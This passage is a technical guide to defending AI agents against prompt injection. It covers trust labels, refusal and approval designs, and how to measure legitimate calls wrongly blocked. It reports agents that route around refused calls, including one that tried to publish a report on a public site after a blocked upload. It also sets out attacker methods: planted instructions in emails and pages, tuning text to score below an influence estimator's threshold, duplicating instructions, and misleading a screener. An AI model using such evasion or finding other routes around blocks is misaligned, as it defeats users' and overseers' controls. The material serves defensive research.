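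Removing half of the unneeded untrusted labels may remove fewer than half of the false blocks, because one remaining label is enough to stop a call. If a call has three such labels and each has an independent, even chance of removal, all three disappear only one time in eight. Xu and colleagues counted labels in this test, not the legitimate calls the policy would have stopped.

Sightline can also use an open model to estimate influence on a closed one. Across pairs of the four small models, this was about as accurate on average as using each model to estimate influence on its own calls. The same small open models stood in for the closed ones, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on a much larger commercial model.

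### Could an attacker hide the influence?

Sightline's miss rate holds for calls that resemble the ones used to set the threshold, but an attacker can write text that doesn't resemble them. Xu and colleagues prove that an input can receive almost no attention and still decide the output. In their constructed example, the input gets about two billionths of a head's attention, yet changing it reverses the answer. In their data, however, each of the 11,746 real influences on Qwen3-8B received at least 1% of the attention in 11 or more heads.

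The proof shows that hidden influence is possible in principle. It doesn't seem to happen by accident in the data, but an attacker might be able to produce it on purpose. The models are public and Xu's team plans to release the trained regressions, so an attacker could write many versions of a planted instruction and keep any that still cause the call but score below the threshold.

Sightline's evaluation includes no attacker of this kind, and it is unclear whether anyone has tested an influence estimator against one. The 34 blocked calls don't show how Sightline would perform against such an attacker, because AgentDojo's attacks weren't written to fool it.

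NeuroTaint's final test replaces one source at a time and checks whether the agent would still have made the call. This is a weakness if an attacker plants the same instruction on two pages. Replacing either page leaves the instruction on the other, so neither appears to have caused the call.

Xu's team measured this effect on a method that removes one input and checks how much less likely the output becomes. With two extra copies in the prompt, the method ranked the real influence above an irrelevant input 54% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sightline did so at least 99% of the time. NeuroTaint might still catch the duplicated instruction if some of its text reached the tool call's arguments.

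Hiding the influence of planted text works less well against RTBAS. If an attacker gets the screener to mark the text as irrelevant, the program blanks it out and the model never acts on it. The attacker would have to get the screener to remove something else, such as the user's instruction not to pay a supplier before Friday. The remaining history could then be entirely trusted, and the early payment would go through.

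A developer could add the same protection to Sightline by deleting the inputs it judges unused, having the model choose a tool call again, and running only that second choice. This takes another model call, but an attacker could no longer succeed just by keeping the planted text's score low. Without that step, a developer could reasonably use the estimates to decide whether to block deletions of backed-up files, and keep using the context label for payments.

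## Refusing, asking or narrowing the call

In the trade-fair run, the program stopped three calls the user wanted: two deletions and the sharing of a rota. How much this hinders the user depends on what the program does next. It can refuse the call and tell the agent why, hold the call until a person decides, run a weaker version of it, or end the run.

### Refusing, and telling the agent why

A refusal works even when nobody is there to answer a question. The program doesn't run the call and gives the agent a message in place of the tool's result. In *Progent* (2025), a system for restricting agents' tool calls, the default message contains the reason for the refusal and a request to "try other tools or arguments" and finish the user's task. In Progent's main example, the program blocks an email and the agent completes the task at the next step.

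Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an auto mode in which a model, rather than the user, judges risky calls. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a false block sets the agent back by a single retry, because the agent reconsiders and usually finds another way.

Retrying often helps less under a containment rule. The program refused to delete the old budget because the agent had read the fair's website, and rewording the call doesn't make the context trusted again. Telling the agent why a call was refused is more useful when the problem is in the arguments. If one recipient isn't allowed to read a message, the agent can drop that recipient or leave out the private part.

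*Environment Steering* (2026) describes a system that supports such repairs. In one example, planted text leads an agent to disclose the wrong social security numbers, and the program returns the rule that the agent may disclose only the requested patient's number. The agent rebuilds the call from that patient's record. The program checks the new arguments and where they came from before running the call.

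If no rewording of a blocked call would get it allowed, the message to the agent should say so. For example, when FORGE, the policy checker in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), blocks an email, it returns a message that the email depends on both untrusted and sensitive data, with advice not to email external addresses. The agent can then stop or move on instead of repeating the call.

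Encouraging an agent to try other tools can also make things worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An agent under an attacker's control may try one tool after another until it finds one the rule doesn't cover. Auto mode therefore hands over to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that a user who denies a call may object to its purpose, and it can feel like overreach when the agent then finds another route to the same result.

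Refusal is appropriate for harmful calls that the task doesn't need. A few calls should be refused even if the user consents. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* advises blocking every attempt by an agent to change its own configuration files, with no option to approve, because an attacker who controls those files may be able to run code outside the agent's restrictions. The user can still edit the files by hand.

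### Running a weaker version, or ending the run

The program can save an email to a new address as a draft instead of refusing it. It can also restrict messages to approved recipients, or run a shell command with read-only files and no network access. The user gets much of the work done without answering a prompt. But the program has to report the change to the agent, or the agent may tell the user it has sent an email that is still in the drafts folder.

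*MERIDIAN* (2026) describes a small system that answers emailed requests, including some that arrive when its designer is normally asleep. The model can read and write files but has no tool for email or the network. A separate program emails each result to one preset address and copies the designer. It sends up to six results a day and holds the rest for the designer to confirm. Planted text could still make the model write something false, but it couldn't change who receives the email. The designer limited the model's reading to one folder after a test showed that it could open files anywhere on the disk, so developers should test these limits as well as configure them.

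The response can also depend on whether the agent could undo the call. *POLAR* (2026) searches for a sequence of calls that would reverse the proposed one, and its strictest policy refuses the call if the search fails or the sequence scores too low. This makes sense for changes to files and bookings but can mislead for disclosures, since someone may have read a file before the agent revokes access to it.

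Ending the run is the most disruptive response. Auto mode does this when a run reaches the refusal limit and has no user to ask. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), a guide to another agent, advises users to reject a sensitive action if they can't confirm that they authorised it, then restart from a clean state. A restart removes the planted text and the untrusted label, but both return if the new run reads the same email. The user also has to find out which parts of the task the first run completed. Ending the run is reasonable after repeated attempts to do something harmful, but too disruptive after a single failed check that may be a false block.

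For the ten-tool assistant, a developer might choose these responses:

| Call that fails the check | If the user is there | If nobody is there |
|---|---|---|
| `send_email` to a new address | ask | save a draft |
| `delete_file` | ask | move the file to a folder for later deletion |
| `share_file` | ask | refuse |
| `run_command` | run it with read-only files and no network or credentials | do the same |
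| `send_payment` | ask | refuse and leave the user a note |

### Approving a call or endorsing an email

The program can ask the user about the call or about the content that made it fail. Kolluri and colleagues illustrate the difference with a harmless email that lists ten tasks, each of which needs a call that runs only in a trusted context. If the agent reads the email in the ordinary way, the context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve ten calls.

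The alternative is endorsement, in which the user decides to treat the email itself as trusted. The program asks the user before the model reads the email and, if the user agrees, relabels it as trusted and shows it to the model. The context stays trusted, so all ten calls run after one decision. The agent must be able to hide the email from the model until the user answers.

Suppose an attacker has added an eleventh item telling the agent to share the contracts folder with an outsider. A user who is approving individual calls sees a separate prompt for this one and can reject it. If the user has instead endorsed the email, the program shares the folder without asking. After the endorsement, the planted text could also influence any later call that requires a trusted context, even in an unrelated part of the task.

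A wrong endorsement can also lead to leaks. Kolluri's team did not let users declare private data public in the same way, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation. But the team's "or" condition for outgoing messages allows a message to go to anyone if the context is trusted. An endorsed email with planted text could therefore make the agent send private files to a stranger without asking the user. A developer who offers endorsement should still require approval for new recipients in any run that contains endorsed content.

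Endorsement works best for a short text that the user can read in full and that leads to several minor calls. It works poorly for a long document, where the user might miss a planted sentence. Asking is also unnecessary if no sensitive call follows, so Kolluri's agent can choose to read the content without asking and accept the untrusted label.

Copilot CLI and Codex, two coding agents, also let users give broader permission that lasts for a session or longer. Such a standing permission for one tool lets anything the agent reads influence that tool, whereas an endorsement lets a single email influence every tool. NVIDIA considers standing permission inadequate for actions that breach an agent's isolation, such as new network connections, and recommends asking the user every time.

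### What the approval prompt has to show

The program first has to make sure that a person receives the question. Under the Model Context Protocol, either the application or the tool's server can ask the user to confirm a call, but the server can do so only if the application supports it. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) notes that the protocol doesn't specify whether the server should proceed or refuse when the application lacks that support. A confirmation flag set by the model doesn't show that a person approved the call, because planted text can make the model set it.

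*Scan Before You Install* (2026) found similar gaps in seven add-ons for sending Slack messages. Three had no check before sending, one offered an optional review of the draft, and two only instructed the agent to ask for confirmation. The seventh let the user require approval for each message in the application itself.

The prompt also has to give the user enough information to decide. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in products show a raw command on a single line. Microsoft acknowledges that its approvals, which name the tool and the conflicting label, are coarse.

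Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give an example in which neither the command nor the recipient looks wrong. A user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Planted text in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user can recognise the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

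Hossain's team tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged 12 proposed calls, six of them harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful calls approved | Harmless calls approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original restriction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
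| The same facts, arranged to show the call's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The fullest prompt more than halved the share of harmful calls that people approved, but people also took about twice as long and rejected 14.2% of harmless calls instead of 8.3%. These human rejections are also false blocks. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Arranging them better may have helped further, but the adjusted reduction of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

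A good approval prompt would therefore show:

- the user's original request, word for word;
- the exact tool, arguments and recipients, taken from the program's records instead of the agent's description;
- the untrusted content the agent has read and where it came from;
- the combined effect of the call and the earlier steps, with the records that support it;
- whether anyone can undo the call;
- anything the program couldn't establish.

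If any argument changes after the user approves a call, the program should check it again. For some calls, even the exact command doesn't show what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script.

### How carefully people read the prompts

Hossain's volunteers answered only 12 prompts each after two practice rounds, so they had little time to grow tired. In a longer test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

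The drop fits approval fatigue, although people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts. But fatigue can't explain most of the mistakes, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Asking less often would probably help, but it wouldn't make these testers reliable reviewers. They also had less to lose in a test environment than in their own projects. Anthropic published the results to support making auto mode the default, and reports that auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

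In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the calls are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. People reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests they think harder about a single larger decision. This is some support for asking users to endorse an email once instead of approving ten calls, although people may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

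Many users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links 105 of 290 incident reports to problems with user review. In 80 of them, the agent's actions ran without individual approval, in some cases because the user had turned off approval prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session.

### A simulation of when to ask

In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) simulated 13 tasks and 12 tools to measure how much approval adds when a program already limits each task to the calls it needs. Their strongest attacker controls the model completely and tries every available attack.

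The program's limits blocked all attacks except those that misused permitted calls, such as by writing a false report. These attacks succeeded in 23.1% of runs, with an average harm of 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 10. The figures are consistent with attacks succeeding on three of the 13 tasks, with a harm of 3 each.

The team then added a simulated reviewer for calls with a harm score of at least 8, or at least 3 once untrusted input had arrived. Attack success fell from 23.1% to 8.7%, and average harm fell to 0.26. Honest tasks needed an average of 0.57 approvals, and completion was 0.8% lower. Reviewing only the calls that scored 8 or more stopped no further attacks, because the program had already blocked the harmful ones.

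Each tool has a fixed score, such as 3 for writing a file, 5 for sending an email, 7 for deleting a file and 8 for running a shell command. The team varied two thresholds, one for calls that always need review and one for calls that need it only after untrusted input. Each cell below shows the average harm under attack, then approvals per honest task.

| Always review from | Review after untrusted input from 3 | From 5 | From 8 |
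|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26; 0.93 | 0.26; 0.93 | 0.26; 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.24; 0.79 | 0.69; 0.70 | 0.69; 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.21; 0.56 | 0.69; 0.47 | 0.69; 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.19; 0.38 | 0.69; 0.28 | 0.69; 0.12 |

Raising the threshold for untrusted input from 3 to 5 removes the whole benefit, because the remaining attacks write files, which score only 3. The exception is the top row, where every scored call is reviewed anyway. Raising the other threshold from 8 to 10 cuts approvals by a third and hardly changes the harm. Small differences in the table mean little, because the paper reports values from 0.21 to 0.27 for the same configuration in different places.

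That saving depends on the program already blocking the worst calls. In a version with weaker limits and no working label tracking, raising the threshold from 8 to 10 increased the share of runs with severe harm from 1.7% to 7.7%.

The simulated reviewer catches a harmful call with probability

h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93ᵏ

where L is the average number of approvals per honest task and k counts earlier attack attempts and requests. With L = 0.57, the reviewer catches about 75% of harmful calls at first and 36% after ten earlier requests.

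The team assumed values for the reviewer's accuracy, the harm scores and the rate at which the program loses track of untrusted input, and didn't test review with a real model. The result depends heavily on the reviewer's accuracy. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of harmful calls, as Anthropic's testers did, and the attacker had one try per run, attack success would fall only from 23.1% to about 20%.

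Repeated requests also raise the risk of a mistaken approval. A reviewer who misses one harmful call in ten has a 93% chance (1 − 0.9²⁵) of approving at least one of 25 such calls. When the simulation used approval without the program's other limits, the attacker achieved a severe action in every run.

Capping approval requests at one per run and automatically refusing after that reduced that figure to 17.3%, but lowered honest completion by about four percentage points. With the program's other limits in place, the same cap lowered average harm from 0.24 to 0.04 and honest completion by about half a point. But it would stop the ten-item to-do list after the first item, so a developer would have to set the cap for each task or let the user endorse the list.

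### Asking only when a detector finds something suspicious

Another way to reduce approvals is to ignore untrusted input that looks harmless when deciding whether to require one. *SentryBench* (Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed, 2026) tested this for emergency-response agents that can send public alerts, dispatch responders and look up citizens' records. Because callers are strangers, a rule based on trust labels would hold every dispatch that followed an emergency call, and the delay could be fatal.

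The gate counts how many of a fixed set of suspicious patterns appear in untrusted text. If it finds at least one, it sends any sensitive call to a person. A second condition is meant to catch overly broad requests for citizens' records, but it also requires at least one suspicious pattern, so it never holds a call that the first condition would allow.

By design, the gate adds no false blocks when the detector finds nothing, but a harmless message that happens to match a pattern would still trigger it. The full defence also marks untrusted text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. Yusuf and colleagues compared the full defence with no defence and with a prompt telling the model not to act when in doubt.

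| Model | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Genuine emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | none | 2.7% | 37.5% |
| | cautious prompt | 1.8% | 65.0% |
| | full defence with gate | 0.0% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 3.7% | 44.4% |
| | cautious prompt | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| | full defence with gate | 3.7% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5 | none | 0.0% | 62.5% |
| | cautious prompt | 0.0% | 100.0% |
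| | full defence with gate | 0.0% | 37.5% |

The cautious prompt was the worst choice because it made two of the models miss every genuine emergency. The gate's contribution is harder to judge. Yusuf and colleagues attribute any reduction in missed emergencies to the marking and instructions, and the GPT-5 improvement appears to be only two emergencies out of eight. These older models also resisted nearly every attack without any defence, so the gate had few successful attacks to prevent. The one attack that succeeded against the full defence matched none of the patterns, and the gate never fired.

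With a detector, the agent in the triage example could fix the genuine typo without approval, but it could also insert the attacker's installation command, because the attacker's issue may also contain no suspicious instruction. A rule based on labels would hold both changes for approval.

An attacker can also put a suspicious phrase in an emergency report to delay the agent's dispatch until someone approves it. Even so, the detector seems the better choice when waiting is dangerous and most untrusted messages are genuine. A payment can usually wait a few minutes, so a developer can hold every payment that follows untrusted input and use the detector to add a warning to the approval prompt.

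## Measuring how often legitimate calls are blocked

The share of legitimate calls that a rule blocks depends on which calls the developer includes in the total. In the same runs, a rule might block 12% of legitimate calls when the total includes every search and file read, but 60% when it includes only calls to the tools that the rule covers.

### What to count

The measurement starts with benign tasks, which are ordinary user requests that the agent carries out with no attacker present. From these runs, the developer can calculate three rates:

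- The rate per call is the number of false blocks divided by the number of legitimate calls to any tool.
- The rate per covered call is the number of false blocks divided by the number of legitimate calls to tools that the rule covers.
- The rate per task is the share of benign tasks in which the program stops at least one legitimate call.

The rate per call works best for comparing rules that cover different tools, because the total number of calls stays the same. The rate per covered call shows how often a sensitive tool is unavailable when the agent needs it. Users are most likely to notice the rate per task. However, one approval is less trouble than ten, so Kolluri and colleagues report task completion at several numbers of approvals.

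Developers who measure only how many benign tasks are blocked can miss an increase in flagged benign calls. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a system that compares an agent's calls with a plan of what the user's task needs. Limiting the scope of each planned tool raised the share of benign calls the system flagged from 10.1% to 17.3%, but the share of benign tasks it blocked stayed at 16.2%.

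Some blocks in attack-free runs are correct, because a model can attempt unauthorised actions by mistake. In tests with real models, Aljumaily and colleagues found that a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, took unauthorised actions in 40% of attack-free runs. A monitor that limited each task to the calls it needed stopped these actions, and task completion rose from 50% to 71%. Counting those blocks as false would have overstated how often the monitor blocked legitimate calls. The larger Qwen2.5-7B took no unauthorised actions and completed 99% of tasks with or without the monitor.

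A false alarm in TaintBench means only that a detector reported an influence that the test's designers had not intended, so it is not the same as a false block.

### A worked example

Suppose a rule stops every call to a covered tool once the context is untrusted. For each covered tool i, let sᵢ be its share of the legitimate covered calls, and let uᵢ be the chance that the context is untrusted when the agent calls it. With n covered tools, the rate per covered call is

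s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ + … + sₙuₙ

To see why, suppose the agent makes C covered calls. Tool i receives sᵢC of them, and the program stops uᵢsᵢC of those. Adding up the stopped calls and dividing by C gives the formula.

In an invented test, the ten-tool assistant carries out 100 benign tasks and makes 1,000 legitimate calls. Of these, 600 follow untrusted input. The developer's rule covers four tools, including `save_draft`, which probably doesn't need it. They receive 200 of the calls:

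| Covered tool | Legitimate calls | Share of covered calls | Calls after untrusted input | Chance of an untrusted context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `send_email` | 80 | 40% | 56 | 70% |
| `delete_file` | 50 | 25% | 20 | 40% |
| `share_file` | 40 | 20% | 14 | 35% |
| `save_draft` | 30 | 15% | 30 | 100% |
| Total | 200 | 100% | 120 | 60% |

The formula gives 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.35 + 0.15 × 1.00 = 0.60, so the rule blocks 60% of covered calls. Because covered calls are a fifth of all calls, the rule blocks 12% of calls overall.

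Blanket blocking would stop all 600 calls that follow untrusted input, or 60% of the total. The tool-scoped rule makes a fifth as many false blocks, but the extra calls it allows are all to tools outside the rule, such as searches and file reads. Calls to send an email or delete a file are equally likely to be blocked under both policies.

The developer now considers two changes. The first is to trust internal sources, such as the staff directory and files that only employees can edit. In this example, those sources were the only untrusted input before 70 of the 120 blocked calls, so trusting them would leave 50 calls blocked. The second is to leave `save_draft` out of the rule.

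| Policy | False blocks | Share of all 1,000 calls | Share of covered calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket blocking | 600 | 60% | 60% of 1,000 |
| Tool-scoped rule | 120 | 12% | 60% of 200 |
| Tool-scoped rule, internal sources trusted | 50 | 5% | 25% of 200 |
| Tool-scoped rule, `save_draft` exempt | 90 | 9% | 53% of 170 |

Exempting drafts removes a quarter of the false blocks, but the rate per covered call falls only from 60% to 53%, because the 30 exempted calls no longer count as covered. The rate can even rise when the rule improves. If the developer found a safe way to exempt `share_file` instead, false blocks would fall from 120 to 106, but the rate per covered call would rise to 66% (106 of 160). A developer should compare different lists of tools by the rate per call or the number of false blocks per 100 tasks.

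The two changes may also unblock some of the same calls. If trusting internal sources unblocks none of the 30 `save_draft` calls, making both changes leaves 20 false blocks. If it unblocks all 30, exempting `save_draft` too has no further effect, and 50 remain.

For a rule with more conditions, uᵢ becomes the chance that the call fails the whole check. For example, if the rule used the "or" condition for outgoing messages and the recipients of half the 56 stopped emails could already read the content, there would be 92 false blocks instead of 120.

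These totals don't determine the rate per task. The 120 false blocks fall in 30 tasks if the program stops four legitimate calls in each affected task, or in 60 tasks if it stops two.

### Why long runs have more false blocks

The chance that the context is untrusted depends on how much the agent reads before it acts. Suppose each read has a chance q of returning something untrusted, independently of the other reads. All k reads are trusted with probability (1 − q)ᵏ, so the context is untrusted with probability

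1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

| Reads before the sensitive call | q = 0.2 | q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 36% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 23% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% |
| 20 | 99% | 64% |

If an agent makes five reads before a sensitive call, reducing the share of reads that are untrusted (q) from 0.2 to 0.05 cuts the chance of a false block from 67% to 23%. But an agent that reads 20 items first will still have most of its sensitive calls blocked, even at q = 0.05. Sensitive calls often come late, since an agent usually gathers information before it sends or changes anything, so the share of all calls that follow untrusted input can underestimate the share of sensitive calls that do.

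The calculation assumes that reads are independent, which they often aren't. If a fifth of runs read only customers' emails and the rest read only internal files, q is 0.2. The context is then untrusted in 20% of runs however many items the agent reads, but the formula predicts 67% after five reads.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, provides data that can be used to check this assumption. Liu tested detectors that scan the result of each tool call for planted instructions, and counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its results. None of the results contained an attack. The AgentDojo tasks had 3.5 results each on average, and those from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents, had 2.3. Using these averages for k gives:

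| Detector and benchmark | Harmless results flagged | Tasks blocked, according to the formula | Tasks blocked in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2, AgentDojo | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard, AgentDojo | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1, AgentDojo | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% |
| ProtectAI v2, τ-bench | 66.9% | 92% | 80.3% |

The formula is close for one detector and as much as 20 percentage points too high for another. Part of the error comes from using the average number of results per task, since tasks vary in length. The rest probably comes from clustering, where a detector flags several results in the same task. Prompt Guard 1 flagged slightly more results than ProtectAI v2 but blocked far fewer tasks. These detectors judge text instead of tracking where it came from, but trust labels could cluster in the same way. The formula gives a useful rough estimate before testing, but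 the developer should then measure the rate per task directly.

The estimate also depends on how often an agent reads untrusted content. Aljumaily and colleagues assumed in their simulation that 40% of honest runs contained it. Among the settings where review after untrusted input still reduced harm, the one with the lowest workload needed 0.38 approvals per honest task, and untrusted input triggered most of them. That number would nearly double for an agent that read untrusted content in 80% of runs.

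### What happens after the first block

The worked example uses runs in which every call went through. Once the program blocks a call, the agent may retry it, try another tool or give up, so the later calls differ from those in the original run. Retries raise the number of blocks, while giving up lowers it because the agent never makes the later calls.

In shadow mode, the program records which calls it would have stopped but lets them all run. Up to the first such call, the run is the same as it would be with the rule on, apart from the model's randomness. Shadow mode therefore gives a good estimate of the share of tasks with at least one false block. It is less reliable for the total number of blocks under a rule that refuses calls, because the agent makes its later calls after seeing calls succeed that the rule would have refused.

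If the program asks for approval and the user always approves legitimate calls, the agent sees the same results as in shadow mode, so the total is a good estimate of the number of approval prompts. If the rule refuses calls instead, the developer has to rerun the tasks with the rule on to find out how many the agent still completes.

### Published false-block figures

Few published tests directly measure how often a containment rule blocks legitimate calls. The figures published for three systems with related checks each measure something different, though a developer might be tempted to use them instead.

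Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *AGATE*, present a program that checks both whether someone authorised a call and whether the call contains material from an earlier source. It stores fragments of what the agent reads and looks for them in later calls. In a test with 11 benign file-processing scenarios, six contained at least one denial. There were eight denials in total:

| Cause of the denial | Denials |
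|---|---|
| The agent reused content legitimately | 5 |
| The program matched only a file's name during a read | 2 |
| The transfer matched a rule that the operator had set | 1 |

The last denial shows why a developer has to define "false block" before counting them. The program enforced the operator's rule correctly, but the scenario was benign. If the operator didn't mean to forbid that transfer, the mistake is in the rule, but the user still loses a legitimate call.

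Six of the 11 scenarios (55%) contained a denial, with a 95% interval from about 23% to 83%. The agent may have recovered and finished the task in those scenarios, and Zhang and colleagues warn against reading the figure as a task-failure rate.

They also eliminated four of the false denials by having the program check only the fields that transmit data. Calls to the shell tool included a description or justification, which sometimes repeated text the agent had just read, and the program had treated this as an attempt to send the text somewhere. It still checked the commands after the change. This fix helps a rule that checks arguments, but not one that uses only the context label, because that rule blocks the call whatever its fields contain.

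Counting denials can also be misleading when comparing policies. In 12 attack scenarios with business tools, AGATE recorded 28 denials when the operator had permitted 22 tools, 21 when each scenario had a minimal list of permitted tools, and 19 when the list was empty. The strictest setting produced the fewest denials, possibly because early refusals stopped some agents from reaching later calls, but each setting was a separate round of runs. The researchers didn't measure whether agents with an empty list could still complete benign tasks.

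*MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that copy passwords and keys to the wrong place with no attacker involved. Its guard blocks writes that contain a secret the agent read earlier. The guard tracks private data rather than untrusted input, so it resembles the permitted-flow policy more than the trusted-action policy.

In 387 pairs of runs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 40.1% of runs without the guard included an unsafe write, compared with 4.7% of runs with it. The guard may not account for all of the difference, because the two sets of runs took place about three months apart and used different versions of the test code, and the task prompts differed in 345 of the 387 pairs.

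In an earlier version of the work, Li and colleagues claimed that the guard fully preserved the agents' usefulness on tasks that didn't require copying a secret. They described their evidence as a simulation that replayed the guard over recorded runs from five models. They withdrew both claims after finding nothing in their data or code that reproduced them. The evidence actually came from live runs on one model, so the 4.7% doesn't show that the guard had no effect on usefulness.

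They also report a smaller but better-controlled test, with 39 pairs of runs on 15 tasks in which an agent copied information from a browser. The prompts were identical, and both sets of runs were collected on the same day. With the guard, unsafe writes fell from 79.5% to 51.3% of runs. The guard blocked at least one write in 69.2% of its runs, yet task success was 79.5% with the guard and 76.9% without it. Many agents evidently completed the task despite a block, perhaps by writing the file again without the secret. But the 95% interval for the change in success runs from a 15.4-point loss to a 20.5-point gain, so the guard could still substantially reduce task success.

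*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) reports the lowest published rate of false blocks, 1.2%, or six of 500 benign calls (95% interval about 0.6% to 2.6%). Its program searches the arguments of each call for 22 patterns associated with attacks, such as database commands that try to bypass a password check. All six false blocks were database queries that used "OR" in a way that resembled one of these patterns.

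Aegis's 1.2% false-block rate isn't comparable with the 60% in the worked example. Aegis doesn't track where content came from, so it can let a call through after untrusted input if nothing in the arguments looks suspicious. In the trade-fair run, it would probably have let the agent share the rota with Priya, which the containment rule stopped. The total used to calculate the 1.2% also includes file reads and text processing, many of which a tool-scoped rule wouldn't cover. Every false block was on a database query, so Aegis's own rate could be much higher for an agent that mostly queries databases.

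### Choosing tasks for the test

A test can make any containment rule look harmless if its tasks never trigger the rule. In the first set of benign tasks in *MemLineage* (2026), the agent either made sensitive calls with no untrusted content behind them or used untrusted content only to answer harmless questions. Those tasks couldn't show how often a rule based on the context label blocks legitimate calls. A second set mixed trusted and untrusted content before sensitive calls, and the rule had to deny every call.

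The developer should therefore include tasks that need both untrusted input and a sensitive call, such as reading a customer's email and then updating a file. In some tasks, the call should depend on the untrusted content, as deleting the booking form did in the trade-fair run. In others, the agent should read untrusted content before making a call that doesn't depend on it, as when it tried to delete the old budget. Recording false blocks separately for each kind of task shows how many better tracking could remove.

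Few public benchmark tasks require an agent to change its plan because of something it reads. According to *AgentDyn* (2026), only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks do. Benchmarks also rarely include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a notice on a checkout page that the user must log in first. A defence that ignores such instructions can do well on these tests but fail on ordinary websites.

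A test made only of difficult tasks will overstate how often users encounter a block, so the developer needs a second set of tasks, sampled from normal use, to measure the rates. The difficult tasks are still useful because they help the developer find false blocks and their causes.

Before either set is run, two people should independently mark which calls would be legitimate. Some cases will be unclear. Li and colleagues had two outside annotators judge whether each of 147 tasks required copying a secret, and they disagreed on nine. Settling disagreements before the test prevents the developer from calling a block correct because doing so improves the result.

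### Running the test

A quick first check doesn't need a model. Liu took the correct sequence of tool calls that a benchmark supplies for each task and ran it directly. A developer can do the same, attach trust labels to the results and record the context label before each sensitive call. This exposes obviously wrong labels, but it will probably undercount false blocks because a real agent makes extra searches, any of which can make the context untrusted.

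The next step is to run the real agent in shadow mode with its actual data sources, because results on other text can be misleading. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of ordinary emails in Liu's test but 66.9% of the harmless tool results from τ-bench. Shadow mode doesn't stop attacks, so the test should use copies of accounts and files, or keep any approval steps the agent already has.

For each sensitive call, the log needs to record:

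- the task and the tool;
- the context label;
- every untrusted source that the agent had read by then;
- which condition failed, if any;
- whether the call was legitimate.

The developer can then count false blocks for each tool and source. A high count for one tool may mean that its condition is too strict. For each source, the most useful count is the number of stopped calls that would go through if that source alone became trusted. Suppose the assistant had read internal sources before 80 of the 120 stopped calls, but had also read outside emails before 10 of those 80. Trusting internal sources would let only 70 calls through, because the outside emails would still block the other 10.

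Every rate needs a confidence interval. If 30 of 100 tasks contain a false block, the 95% interval is about 22% to 40%. Intervals for per-call rates are harder to calculate because calls from the same task aren't independent. For the 120 false blocks among 200 covered calls, the usual formula gives 53% to 67%, which is too narrow if most of the calls came from a few long tasks.

A bootstrap that resamples whole tasks avoids this problem. The developer draws 100 tasks at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. If the agent runs each task several times, a task's runs should be drawn together. Rates for individual tools remain uncertain when there are few calls. A tool with no false blocks in 20 independent calls could still have a true rate of about 14%.

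The developer then turns the rule on, repeats the same tasks and compares completion. It helps to decide beforehand how large a loss would be acceptable. Aljumaily and colleagues set a limit of 10 percentage points. With 78 benign runs in each condition, they estimated that the monitor caused no change on Qwen2.5-7B, with an interval of six points either way, which is within the limit. The small MCPHunt test would not have met that limit, because its interval included a 15-point loss.

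### Testing attacks on the same configuration

A low false-block rate is easy to achieve by checking less. The developer therefore has to test attacks with the same tools, labels and conditions that produced the rate. *SafeFlow* (2026), which describes a system that tracks information through groups of agents, reports both kinds of error for four versions of its policy:

| Labels in the policy | False-positive rate | Attacks that succeeded |
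|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.4% | 22.1% |
| 7 | 5.9% | 12.7% |
| 10 | 6.1% | 10.4% |
| 14 | 7.4% | 8.9% |

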